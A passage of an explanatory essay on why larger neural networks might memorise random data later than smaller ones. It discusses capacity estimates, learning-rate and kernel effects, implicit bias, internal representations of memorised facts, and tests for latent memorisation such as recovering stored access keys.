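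*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained while the rest of a language model stays unchanged. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, stored at least 2 bits per adapter parameter. For the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, measured storage on the largest dataset was zero. The adapter had still learned something, since encoding an unseen random sequence took about 840 bits after training, down from 1,068. The original model's predictions suited ordinary text, so the adapter first had to learn the general statistics of random tokens. The measure counts storage only when a sequence takes fewer than 704 bits to encode, and no training sequence fell below that threshold within 16,000 updates.

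In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, the blogger Boris the Brave measured capacity in a much simpler network. The network receives the row and column of an entry in a table of random bits and has to output the bit stored there. Its loss reached zero when it had about half as many parameters as the table had entries, or about 2 bits per parameter.

This estimate is lower than 3.6 bits per parameter, perhaps partly because it requires the network to get every entry right, whereas Morris and colleagues count everything a model has stored, even if much of the data remains unlearned. They note that early research on single-layer networks found a limit of 2 bits per parameter.

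A network can store a random table with fewer hidden units than the table has entries because one unit can cover several entries. Boris the Brave gives this example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One hidden unit can be active when the row is 1 or 3 and the column is 1 or 3, which covers four of the 1s. Another can be active when the row is 1 or 2 and the column is 2, which covers the remaining two. Adding the two units reproduces the table. The best construction of this kind that Boris the Brave found stores 1.58 bits per parameter. How the trained network reaches 2 bits per parameter is still unexplained.

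The first unit uses an accidental agreement between rows 1 and 3 in columns 1 and 3. A network with little capacity has to rely on such accidents, while one with ample capacity can store entries more separately. If fitting accidental regularities takes time, then by this reasoning it should delay small networks more than large ones.

Morris and colleagues similarly found that models trained on natural text began to generalise only when the dataset exceeded the models' capacity. One theory they offer, which resembles Barron and White's, is that a model without room to store examples separately has to find what they have in common. A larger model would then have less need to find patterns, whereas under the pattern-seeking explanation it would search for them for longer.

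### How full the network is

Capacity can explain why a model never memorises a dataset, but only if the dataset is too big for it. Suppose an experimenter trains models of 1 million and 10 million parameters on 1,000 random sequences of 64 tokens, drawn from 16 symbols. Each token holds log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the data hold

1,000 × 64 × 4 = 256,000 bits

At 3.6 bits per parameter, about 71,000 parameters could store them. Both models have far more parameters than that, so limited capacity cannot explain a difference between the models. The next table shows the same calculation with lower capacity estimates.

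| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed | Share of the 1-million-parameter model filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 71,000 | 7% |
| Boris the Brave | 2 | 128,000 | 13% |
| Song and Ye | 0.785 | 326,000 | 33% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, lowest value | 0.5 | 512,000 | 51% |

By every estimate, the smaller model has enough capacity to memorise the data. The estimates differ because they come from different tasks and training settings. For example, Song and Ye trained with dropout and strong weight decay, and their networks predicted one label per example instead of every token in a sequence.

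However, a network can memorise slowly well before it reaches capacity. In Song and Ye's formula, memorisation time rises exponentially with the share of capacity that the data fill. If the formula held for this example, the smaller model would need about 26 times as many epochs as the larger one. Nobody has tested the formula on sequences like these, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows that spare capacity favours the larger model.

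*Memorization for Good* (2023) separates the number of trainable parameters from the size of the network. The researchers used the same GPT-2 model throughout and trained it to reproduce a message, but let its weights change only in a limited number of random directions, each of which counts as one trainable parameter.

| Length of message | Epochs with 10,000 free parameters | Epochs with 100,000 free parameters | Reduction |
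|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 1,673 | 184 | 89% |
| 1,000 tokens | 58 | 45 | 22% |

Extra parameters helped greatly with the long message and only a little with the short one. Song and Ye found the same diminishing return on random labels.

### How quickly errors shrink

The effect of the learning rate is easiest to calculate in a linearised network. Small changes to an ordinary network's parameters change its outputs almost proportionally. In the linearised network, this proportionality holds, with the same constants, throughout training.

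Suppose gradient descent minimises half the sum of squared errors over n targets. Let e be the list of errors, each an output minus its target. Let J be a table whose entry for output i and parameter p is the amount by which output i changes per unit change in p. One update then works as follows:

1. Gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by Δθ = −η Jᵀe.
2. The outputs change by JΔθ = −η JJᵀe.
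3. The targets stay the same, so the errors change by the same amount as the outputs. Writing K for JJᵀ gives e(t + 1) = (I − ηK) e(t), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged.

The matrix K is the network's kernel. Its entry for two examples is large if an update that changes the output for one also changes it for the other. Mathematically, it is possible to split e into components that K only multiplies by a number. This number, λ, is the eigenvalue of the component. Each update therefore multiplies the component by 1 − ηλ, and after t updates what remains of it is

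(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ exp(−ηλt)

The approximation is good when ηλ is small. Reducing a component to 1% of its starting value takes about ln(100)/(ηλ), or 4.6/(ηλ), updates. The eigenvalues in the next table are invented.

| Model | λ | η | Updates to cut the error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0.1 | 46 |
| Large | 4 | 0.1 | 12 |
| Large | 4 | 0.01 | 115 |

Without the approximation, the counts are about 44, 9 and 113. The larger model is about five times as fast as the smaller one at the same learning rate, but takes about two and a half times as long at a tenth of that rate. Comparing the first row with the third would therefore show delayed memorisation, even though neither model had searched for anything.

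Developers often give larger models lower learning rates. If the large model in this example had one-sixth of the small model's learning rate, the same ratio as between Tirumala and colleagues' largest and smallest models, it would need about 69 updates, compared with 46 for the small one.

The learning rate can also be too high. An error component shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/λ. At η = 0.6, each update multiplies the size of the small model's error by 0.4 and the large model's by 1.4. A fixed rate that works well for small models may therefore stop the largest ones from converging.

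### A fair comparison of sizes

Whether the kernel's eigenvalues grow with a network's size depends partly on how the network is parameterised. If the output is s times a weighted sum of m hidden units, and only the weights in that sum are trained, the kernel entry for two examples is s² times a sum of m products, one for each unit. Doubling the width therefore roughly doubles the eigenvalues when s = 1, but leaves them about the same when s = 1/√m. Both versions can represent the same functions, but at a fixed learning rate only the first learns faster as width increases.

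A network's parametrisation is the choice of these scaling factors and of each layer's starting values and learning rate. Attri and Guth used maximal-update parametrisation, which is designed so that a learning rate that works at one width also works at others. This reduces the need for tuning but does not guarantee a fair comparison. Maximal-update parametrisation mainly concerns width, so an experimenter who also adds layers should check that the same rate still works.

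A more direct method is to try several learning rates for each model size and compare the shortest memorisation times. The best rate for this comparison is the one that gives the fastest memorisation, which may not be the one that gives the lowest final loss. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the range was too narrow.

In the linearised network, tuning the learning rate removes any advantage from multiplying all the eigenvalues by the same number. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate and the smallest determines when the last error disappears, so training time after tuning depends on the ratio between them. Network size therefore affects the tuned training time only if it changes this ratio.

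There is reason to think it does. Suppose the rows of J are independent random vectors, which might be roughly true if the examples had nothing in common. For n targets and P parameters, the eigenvalues then lie, apart from a common factor, between (√P − √n)² and (√P + √n)², by a standard result in random-matrix theory. The next table shows how long the slowest error component takes to fall to 1% with η = 1/λ_max, where λ_max is the network's own largest eigenvalue, and with a quarter of that rate.

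| Parameters per target | Largest eigenvalue divided by smallest | Updates at η = 1/λ_max | Updates at a quarter of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 154 | 623 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 15 | 66 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 4 | 25 |

With comparable learning rates, the network with more parameters is always faster. But going from 10 to 100 parameters per target saves only 11 updates, and if the larger network's rate is four times too low, it needs 25 updates while the smaller one needs 15. The same mistake would not make the largest network slower than the smallest. In this idealised case too, the learning rate is most likely to reverse the ranking when both networks have many more parameters than targets.

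Real examples share features, so their eigenvalues vary much more than those in this calculation. The calculation also assumes that every update uses the whole dataset. It gives a reason to expect larger networks to memorise faster even after tuning, but it cannot predict how long an actual transformer will take.

### Where the linearised network misleads

If the linearised formula were exact, memorisation time would be inversely proportional to the learning rate. Song and Ye's tests at two widths give a rough check of this. The predictions in the next table start from the highest rate for the wider network and the lowest rate for the narrower one.

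| Network | Learning rate | Predicted epochs | Measured epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 216 | 0.001 | starting value | 17 |
| Width 216 | 0.0003 | 57 | 42 |
| Width 216 | 0.0001 | 170 | 120.5 |
| Width 64 | 0.0001 | starting value | 1,507 |
| Width 64 | 0.0003 | 502 | 558 |
| Width 64 | 0.001 | 151 | 814 |

The prediction is roughly right for the wider network, but it fails for the narrower one at the highest learning rate, where raising the rate slowed memorisation. The data filled about 38% of the narrower network's estimated capacity and less than 4% of the wider one's. Large updates may have disturbed examples that the narrower network had already stored, though Song and Ye did not measure this directly.

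Song and Ye also used a version of Adam, a training method that rescales the step for each parameter. Its step size depends much more on the learning rate than on the size of the gradient, so the kernel formula does not apply directly. An update can still change a larger network's output more, because more parameters move at once, so there is still a risk of choosing a learning rate that suits only one network size.

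The linearised formula also assumes that the kernel K never changes. If that were true, a model would memorise a new set of random sequences about as fast as it memorised an earlier set of the same kind. A fixed kernel therefore cannot account for meta-memorisation, the speed-up that Nguyen and colleagues found. Since the speed-up lasts longer in larger models, the formula probably understates their advantage.

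The derivation uses squared error, whereas language models train on cross-entropy and researchers often measure accuracy, which can reach 100% long before the errors fall to 1%. The exact update counts should therefore not carry over to real models. But in real models too, a difference in memorisation time at one learning rate combines the effect of size with the effect of the rate.

### Preference for simple functions

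Many parameter settings can fit the same training data. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of these solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Researchers usually use it to explain why networks that could memorise still generalise. It might also explain delayed memorisation in larger networks, if they were more strongly biased towards simple functions and took longer to reach the complex ones that random data require.

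The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* attributes part of the bias towards simplicity to the design of the networks. Valle Pérez and collaborators found that randomly chosen parameter values are exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. Only a tiny share of parameter settings should therefore fit random labels.

A calculation by Song and Ye limits what follows from this. Any one parameter setting gives fixed predictions for n examples. If each label is one of V equally likely options, the chance that random labels match all these predictions is V⁻ⁿ. This chance is the same for every setting, so the expected share of settings that fit n random labels is V⁻ⁿ for every network, regardless of its size or how strongly it favours simple functions.

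The typical share can still differ from the average. Suppose there are two examples, each labelled 0 or 1. An unbiased network might produce each of the four possible labellings for 25% of its parameter settings. A biased network might produce 00 and 11 for 40% each, and 01 and 10 for 10% each. The average is still 25%, but half the labellings are now rarer. With many examples, almost all random labellings are complex, so a stronger bias could make the typical one much rarer than the average.

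The delay would then grow with network size only if the bias did too. The essay mentions research on why deeper networks may favour simpler solutions, but gives no such evidence about wider ones. On this argument, adding layers might delay memorisation, but widening existing layers would not necessarily do so.

Gradient descent does not pick parameters at random, so a tiny share of suitable settings does not imply a long wait. Song and Ye considered a network with 100,000 parameters and a dataset that fills 27.5% of its capacity. If the time were inversely proportional to V⁻ⁿ, having to fit the data would multiply it by about e¹⁴⁹⁶². The curve they fitted to their measurements has a factor of e⁴·²⁵, or about 70. They point out that this rules out only estimating the waiting time directly from the share, and that other explanations based on obstacles to training remain possible.

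The essay's second source of simplicity is gradient descent, which learns shared patterns before noise because the updates from examples that share a pattern add up. In kernel terms, shared patterns tend to lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels also have components along those with small eigenvalues.

This explains why one network takes longer on random data than on patterned data, but it does not imply that this difference grows with network size. In the random-matrix example, adding parameters makes the eigenvalues more equal, so the gap between fast and slow components shrinks.

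The essay also discusses work by Saxe and Sodhani, who found that when a network can solve a task in several ways, the one that leads to the fastest learning tends to dominate. Patternless data has no shared rule that would reduce the loss faster, so memorisation has little competition. The argument does not require the network to search for a rule and fail before it starts memorising.

### Preference for small weights

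Another common argument concerns the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Gradient descent that starts near zero often reaches a solution with a small norm, and weight decay strengthens this tendency. If a network needs large weights to memorise random data, its parameters may have to change more before it has done so.

In the linearised network, however, a larger eigenvalue reduces how far the parameters must move. Removing an error of size 1 along a component with eigenvalue λ requires a parameter change of size 1/√λ, which is 1 for the small model in the earlier example and 0.5 for the large one.

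The larger eigenvalue also reduces the error that weight decay leaves behind. In a linear model that starts from zero, a penalty of strength w leaves a fraction w/(λ + w) of the error in place, however long training continues. For w = 0.02, the small model keeps 2% of its error and never reaches the 1% target, while the large model keeps 0.5%. If a parametrisation holds the eigenvalues constant as the network grows, both differences disappear. The larger model is not delayed in either case.

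In *How does memorization affect l2?*, Liu (2026) measured how memorisation changes the norm in an actual network. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for 1,000 updates on random inputs with random labels from 17 classes. Liu varied the number of training examples from 50 to 25,600. The norm grew more with each increase in examples up to about 3,200, and grew less with further increases.

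The peak came near the network's estimated capacity. Liu assumes roughly 10,000 parameters and 2 bits per parameter. Each label holds log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, so the network could store about 5,000 labels. Liu suggests that the weights barely need to move when there is little data, and that conflicting gradients limit their movement when there is too much.

The decline may instead have occurred because 1,000 updates were too few for the larger datasets. Longer training would show whether the norm eventually grew more. The post, which was partly written by an AI agent, presents the link to capacity as a hypothesis.

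Liu tested only one network size, so the experiment does not show whether larger networks memorise later. If the peak follows capacity, a larger network trained on the same small dataset would be further below its peak, and there would be no reason to expect its weights to need to grow more. Confirming this would require comparing networks of different sizes.

### Very large networks at high learning rates

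In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern proposes a way to train very large networks so that they would memorise little. Language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, would train on small, varied datasets while the learning rate repeatedly rose to a high value and fell again.

The reasoning is that memorised details depend on precise parameter values, so high learning rates would destroy them by continually moving the parameters. A general method that works across many parameter settings could survive these changes. Gwern calls the jump from a memorising solution to a general one "catapulting", and expects a model that makes this jump to perform poorly until late in training.

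Gwern labels this proposal speculative and reports no experiment that tests it, but suggests starting with small networks on arithmetic or image classification, where a test would need little compute.

Under the linearised formula, if larger networks have larger eigenvalues, a high learning rate can prevent them from converging while smaller networks still converge. This makes part of the idea plausible, but it does not imply that the larger network would then find a general method. Patternless data has no general method to find, so the larger network might fail to learn.

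Gwern expects networks to memorise first and generalise later, as in grokking, whereas the pattern-seeking explanation puts the search for patterns before memorisation. Gwern notes that today's language models memorise more as they get larger, so the conjecture concerns an unusual way of training and does not explain results at ordinary learning rates.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

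The pattern-seeking explanation predicts a delay in larger models that depends on the absence of patterns and remains after tuning. The alternative explanations make predictions that this one does not.

| Explanation | Would larger models memorise later? | Prediction that pattern-seeking does not make |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | No | The larger model's lead depends on how full the smaller one is, and nearly vanishes when both have ample room |
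| Unsuitable learning rate | Yes, if the rate suits the smaller model better | The larger model is also late on patterned data, and tuning removes both delays |
| Stronger preference for simple functions in deeper networks | Possibly | Adding layers causes a delay, but widening the existing layers does not |
| Preference for small weights | Not in the linearised network | If eigenvalues grow with size, weight decay hinders the smaller model more |
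| Gwern's conjecture | Yes, for very large models at high rates | Lowering the rate allows the same model to memorise much more |

Adding patterned data to the comparison would be an easy way to test the learning-rate explanation. Suppose a pattern has twice the eigenvalue of the random component in each of the earlier models. The small model at η = 0.1 would learn the pattern in about 23 updates, and the large one at η = 0.01 in about 58. The large model would therefore need about two and a half times as many updates as the small one, the same ratio as for the random component.

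A learning rate that slowed all learning equally could not explain the delay Panwar and colleagues report if, under the same settings, their larger models learned strongly patterned data as fast as the smaller ones. The learning rate might still matter if model size changed the eigenvalues of patterned and random components by different factors. Tuning the learning rate separately on each kind of data would also test that possibility.

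## What networks store while they memorise

The timing measurements so far come from a network's outputs, so they show when it reproduces its training data but not what it stored before then or in what form. A network that spent its early training on patterns might differ internally from one that was merely slow. Several research groups have examined what networks contain before and after they memorise.

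### Data points as features

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied how features depend on the amount of training data. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, used a very small network. Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, about ten of which were not zero. The network compressed the list into two numbers, h, and then had to rebuild it:

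h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the input, x′ is the rebuilt list, W and b are the parameters, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Since h has two numbers, we can plot it as a point on a page.

When the training set was small, the points for the training examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner. The 10,000 input features, plotted in the same way, had no visible order. With 5,000 examples or more, the network represented five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the others. At sizes in between, neither plot had a clear pattern. Henighan and colleagues suggest that a network memorises when it treats single data points as features, though they expect this theory to be too simple for real models.

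The polygon also shows why storage gets harder as the number of examples grows. When the network rebuilds one example, the others also contribute to the output, in proportion to how closely their points align with that example's point. With five corners, each neighbour has 0.31 times the weight of the example itself (the cosine of 72°). With 30 corners, it has 0.98 times the weight, and the network needs much larger parameters to separate the two. A network with more than two hidden numbers can place the points further apart, so this gives no reason to expect larger networks to store examples later.

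In a comment published with the paper, the independent researcher Adam Jermyn tested what makes the network switch to general features. The switch came when each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set, whether features were common or rare, and changing the weight decay did not move it. If that holds more widely, a network of any size trained on patternless data should represent examples individually, because no useful feature recurs. However, the toy task does have a pattern, since the correct output is always a copy of the input. The main results also describe networks at the end of training, so they do not show whether a network learns general features before it memorises examples.

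### Exceptions that reuse a rule

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tracked networks as they trained on data that mixed a rule with exceptions. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers. In 5% of these the answer was false, as in 3012 + 2473 = 7143, so the network could fit it only by memorising it.

After 4,000 updates, the network correctly answered almost all the problems that had false training answers, although the correct answers to those problems were never in its training data. It began to switch to the false answers after about 5,000 updates, by which time it had trained on each of them roughly 250 times. At the end of training, it reproduced nearly all the false answers and still solved new problems.

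The network still worked out the correct sum, then replaced it with the memorised false answer. Du and colleagues found this by applying the network's final read-out step to its earlier layers, to see which first digit each layer favoured. On problems with memorised false answers, the third layer gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the false one about 10%. In the fourth and last layer, the figures were close to 0% and 100%.

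A second task shows that memorised answers can depend on such intermediate results. The questions had two steps, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and again some training answers were false. The network must identify the mentor to answer a new question, but could in principle repeat a memorised answer without doing so. When the researchers removed information about the mentor from a middle layer, the probability of the memorised answer still fell substantially, though by less than for new questions. They also estimated that about 19% of all internal connections mattered for new questions, and that 95% of those also mattered for memorised answers.

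The addition network stored exceptions through small changes. One neuron was active for most sums between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. As the network memorised the false answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028 (the correct answer is 7564), the neuron's activity on this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its response to other sums stayed broadly the same. When Du and colleagues reset neuron activity to its values from before memorisation, the network mostly lost the false answers and still solved new problems.

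The network learned addition from the correct examples, not from a pattern in the false answers, and then used it as part of the address at which it stored the exceptions. The false answers do depend slightly on the correct sum, because every digit had to differ from the correct one. Knowing the sum therefore rules out one digit in each place, which leaves 7 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 5,103 possible answers out of 8,000 and saves about 0.65 of 13 bits. That saving is probably too small to explain why the network kept computing the sum.

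These results do not show what a network does on fully random data, where there is no rule to reuse. They also don't show that learning the rule delayed memorisation. The rule might even have helped the network store the exceptions faster by providing useful intermediate results. An experimenter could test this by training the same network on the same 2,000 false answers without the 38,000 correct ones.

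Du and colleagues compared network sizes only by accuracy at the end of training. A network with four layers of width 256 memorised all the false answers, while one with eight layers of width 128 did not. In a much larger network with the design of the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the early layers also computed the correct sum before later layers replaced it.

### A geometry of arbitrary links

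Networks can also build structure out of facts that follow no rule. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and other networks to memorise graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. The links were arbitrary, and the network had to name a node linked to the one it was given.

The researchers distinguish two ways to store the links. Let Φ(u) be the list of numbers by which the network represents node u. In associative memory, these lists are arbitrary, and a separate table W holds the links:

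score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

In geometric memory, there is no table. The network arranges the nodes so that linked ones point in similar directions:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

As a side effect, the second method stores information that no training example contained. Suppose that A is linked to B and B to C, and that the network places them at angles of 0°, 30° and 60°. The score is 0.87 for each linked pair, and 0.5 for A and C, which never appeared together in training. If D, E and F form another chain at 180°, 210° and 240°, the score for A and D is −1. The arrangement therefore shows that A and C belong to the same chain.

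Noroozizadeh and colleagues found such arrangements in practice. Their main graphs had many separate paths of equal length leading out from one central node. The first and last nodes of a path pointed in more similar directions than nodes of different paths did, even when the network had trained only on single links. They then trained networks on the links and, for 75% of the paths, on naming the first node when given the last. On the remaining paths, accuracy was as high as 100% in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes.

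The usual explanations for structure in a network do not explain this geometry well. The networks could have stored the links in a table, because small versions with fixed node representations did so. The geometry also appeared without weight decay or dropout, and it was not the easier solution to find. On a tiny graph, it took about 100 updates to form, whereas the associative table formed within two. In a simpler network, the researchers trace the effect to how cross-entropy training strengthens the broadest relations in a graph, but they leave the question open for transformers.

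Whether this counts as structure in patternless data depends on the definition of structure. A network can't use the other paths to infer which node comes next on a given path, so naming that node is memorisation in the strict sense. However, the links join into paths, whereas a set of unconnected random pairs would have no such chains to represent. In the large graphs, the researchers also trained on each link in both directions, so half of the training examples follow from the other half by a simple rule.

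The geometry is poor support for the pattern-seeking explanation. A search for patterns can delay memorisation only if it comes first, but here the network could store the links almost at once, and the wider structure took longer to form. An organised arrangement inside a network is therefore not evidence that a search for patterns came before memorisation.

### Writing the weights by hand

If researchers understood how a network stores random data, they should be able to set the weights by hand. In 2026, two researchers tried this for random facts, each made up of two input tokens and an arbitrary label. Their network had one hidden layer of units whose activity could not be negative.

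The method assigns each label a set of units, and these sets may overlap. The weights keep all of a label's units inactive on every fact with that label, and activate as many of them as possible on other facts. Each active unit lowers the score of every label it is assigned to, so the correct label scores exactly zero, and any other label scores below zero if at least one of its units is active. The next table shows an invented example with four facts and two units per label.

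| Input pair | Correct label | Activity of X's two units | Activity of Y's two units | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c | X | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0 | −2 |
| a d | Y | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| b c | Y | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| b d | X | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0 | −2 |

X's first unit has weights of +1 from a and d and −1 from b and c, and its second unit has the opposite weights. One unit per label is not enough here, because no single set of weights keeps a unit inactive on both X facts and active on both Y facts.

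The number of facts this method could store grew with network size almost as fast as in trained networks, but trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many at 90% accuracy. When the researchers wrote only the input weights by hand and trained the output weights, the gap shrank to about 3.5 times. At 100% accuracy, the fully hand-written networks fell further behind the trained ones as network size increased.

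Nobody yet knows how the trained networks store the extra facts. The networks seem to mark a label by which units are active, whereas the hand-written method marks it by which are inactive. Their weights also take a spread of values, while the hand-written input weights are all −1, 0 or 1. The researchers point out that even a construction with the same capacity as trained networks might work differently.

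In a side result relevant to model size, they compared networks whose attention learned how much weight to give each of the two tokens with networks that always weighted them equally. Learned attention can do everything that equal weighting can, yet in almost every design the networks with equal weights memorised more facts, by 8% to 39%. The researchers attribute this to training difficulties. A more flexible network can thus do worse on patternless data because it is harder to train, even if it isn't searching for patterns. The comparison measured how much each network memorised in the end, not how soon.

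### Pure memorisers that seem to learn patterns first

A network whose predictions reflect general patterns before individual items has not necessarily learned abstractions first. An earlier study concluded that GPT-2 did, because its next-word predictions after verbs of different classes, such as "give" and "go", began to differ about 50 updates before its predictions after verbs of the same class. A simple word-counting method showed the opposite order.

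Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that this test can't identify abstraction. They simulated learners that estimate the words following each verb only from that verb's own examples. The learners share nothing between verbs and represent no classes. The estimated probability of word t after a verb is

P(t) = (count of t + k) / (n + kV)

where n is the number of words seen after that verb and V is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000. The constant k sets how cautious the learner is. The larger it is, the less a single observation changes the estimate.

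| k | Estimate for a word after seeing it once (starting from 0.1%) | Runs in which classes separated first | Runs in which individual verbs separated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2% | 0% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 70% | 17% |

In the remaining runs, both differences appeared at the same checkpoint or at least one never appeared. The order depends on k because the criterion for classes is relative and the criterion for verbs within a class is absolute. Classes count as separate when verbs differ more between classes than within them, however small the differences are. Verbs within a class count as separate only when their average difference exceeds a fixed amount. A cautious learner keeps all differences small, so it meets the relative criterion long before the absolute one.

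These learners are not neural networks, and they imitate the signs in their predictions, not in internal representations. The simulated verbs also belong to real classes, so the learners are picking up a pattern in the data. Houghton and Kapatsinski accept that transformers may still learn abstractions first, but argue that the order of the two changes does not establish this.

The same problem affects the overthinking test that checks whether larger models' early predictions on random digits follow short rules. An imprecise lookup would follow them too. The associative memory that Nguyen and colleagues simulated averages over many stored sequences until its retrieval improves, and this average favours the most common continuation. Agreement with short rules would therefore support the pattern-seeking explanation only if it were stronger or lasted longer than in a lookup model with the same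 accuracy.

### Sequences a model has stored but does not recite

A model may also store a sequence it fails to produce. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for such cases in Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, two language models whose developers have published the training data and many intermediate versions. They chose passages that appeared only once in training and a standard compression program could shorten by no more than about a fifth.

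The researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn its continuation into the true next 64 tokens. For most passages, this count fluctuated during later training but did not trend up or down. For some, it fell from more than 50 at update 10,000 to fewer than 10 within the next 10,000 updates, apparently without the model seeing the passage again.

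To test whether the earlier version already held these passages, Duan and colleagues did the following:

1. They added a small random number, typically about 0.002, to every parameter.
2. They had the altered model continue the passage.
3. They repeated this 200 times from the same starting version and kept the continuation closest to the true text.

The altered versions of the model from update 10,000 produced text about as close to the true text as the model from update 19,000 did. The method failed for passages that the model never memorised during the period and for passages it had not yet seen. Producing 200 continuations at each of four levels of randomness, without changing the parameters, did not work either. Passages in this hidden state had a clearly lower loss than the others, so the model's probabilities showed a sign of them even though its most likely continuation did not.

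The controls make luck an unlikely explanation, but the passages were not random. One was a website's disclaimer, and another was an automatic Spanish message from a chat channel for the Ubuntu operating system. Such text may be hard to compress on its own but still resemble thousands of other pages. The researchers removed passages that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text, but shorter overlaps could still have helped the model complete the remaining passages later. Repeating the experiment with random strings would settle this.

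Duan and colleagues did not compare model sizes, but their result leaves open the possibility that a model which reproduces its data late had stored it much earlier.

### What different tests reveal about an access key

A model can store much of the information in an access key, the random password that one program uses to log in to another, and still fail to recite the key. Suppose a key has 20 characters, each drawn from 64 symbols, so that it contains 20 × 6 = 120 bits. If a model gives each correct character the probability p, given the characters before it, it has stored 20 × (6 + log₂ p) bits of the key. The table compares this amount with what the model would produce. For the two lowest values of p, it assumes that at every position some wrong character is more probable than the correct one.

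| p | Bits stored | Does the model recite the key? | Chance that one random sample gives the whole key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | No | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 0.4 | 94 | No | 1 in 91 million |
| 0.6 | 105 | Yes | 1 in 27,000 |
| 0.99 | 120 | Yes | 82% |

At p = 0.4, the model has stored more than three-quarters of the key, but the key would not appear as its most likely output or in a few hundred samples. A forecast of memorisation based on recitation at this stage would therefore miss it.

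Successful recitation is the strongest evidence that a model has memorised the key. A model has almost no chance of guessing 120 random bits, so it must have got them from its training data. Testing 200 altered copies of a model and picking the best result barely weakens this evidence, because selection can account for only about 8 of the bits (log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6). Failure to recite the key is only weak evidence that the model hasn't stored it.

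The loss on a particular access key can show that a model has partly stored it. A fair test compares this loss with the loss on new keys of the same format, since the model may have learned only what access keys look like. A training key would have a lower loss than all of 999 new keys by chance only 1 time in 1,000. Such a result shows that the model holds information about the key, but not that anyone could extract it.

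A loss curve for the whole training set is an average, so it doesn't show how much of each key the model has stored. A fall of 10 bits per key could mean that the model has stored 10 bits of every key and would recite none of them, or that it has stored one key in twelve completely and would leak those.

Internal analysis can show where a model holds the key and what retrieving it depends on. If resetting a few neurons removes one key and leaves others intact, those neurons help to store or retrieve it. If the analysis finds nothing, the key may still be there, since Du and colleagues found that networks spread memorised answers over many components. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from a layer, but a probe trained on a single key could memorise that key itself, so its success would show nothing about the model. Applying the network's own read-out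 step to earlier layers, as Du and colleagues did, avoids this problem because it needs no further training.

### Checking for hidden storage across model sizes

To check whether a late model stored its data early, an experimenter could train models of several sizes on the same random keys and save them at regular intervals. The experimenter would then measure how many bits each saved version stores, how well it recites the data after small changes to its parameters, and how well it recites without those changes. The next table gives invented results for a small model and two possible results for a large one.

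| Model (invented data) | Half the bits stored | Half the keys recited after small parameter changes | Half the keys recited normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 updates | 1,800 updates | 2,000 updates |
| Large, late only in reciting | 1,000 updates | 1,500 updates | 3,000 updates |
| Large, late in storing | 2,200 updates | 2,800 updates | 3,000 updates |

When tested by ordinary recitation, the two large models memorise equally late. Only the last one fits the pattern-seeking explanation, though a learning rate that was too low could also explain it.

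Changing each parameter by the same amount may disturb models of different sizes by different amounts. If each of P parameters changes by about 0.002, the total distance moved is 0.002 × √P, or about 6 for a model with 10 million parameters and 63 for one with a billion. The experimenter could instead choose the size of the changes so that every model loses the same small share of the keys it already recites. Keys that were never in the training data would serve as a control at each model size.

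If a large model has stored keys but cannot yet recite them, its learning rate could be too high. Duan and colleagues suggest that further training affects a stored sequence much as random noise does. If so, a high learning rate could keep disturbing keys that the model already holds. The experimenter could check this by copying the model during the delay and briefly training the copy on new random keys at a much lower rate. If the copy began to recite the old keys without further training on them, the model had already stored them, and the high learning rate was preventing the model from reciting them.
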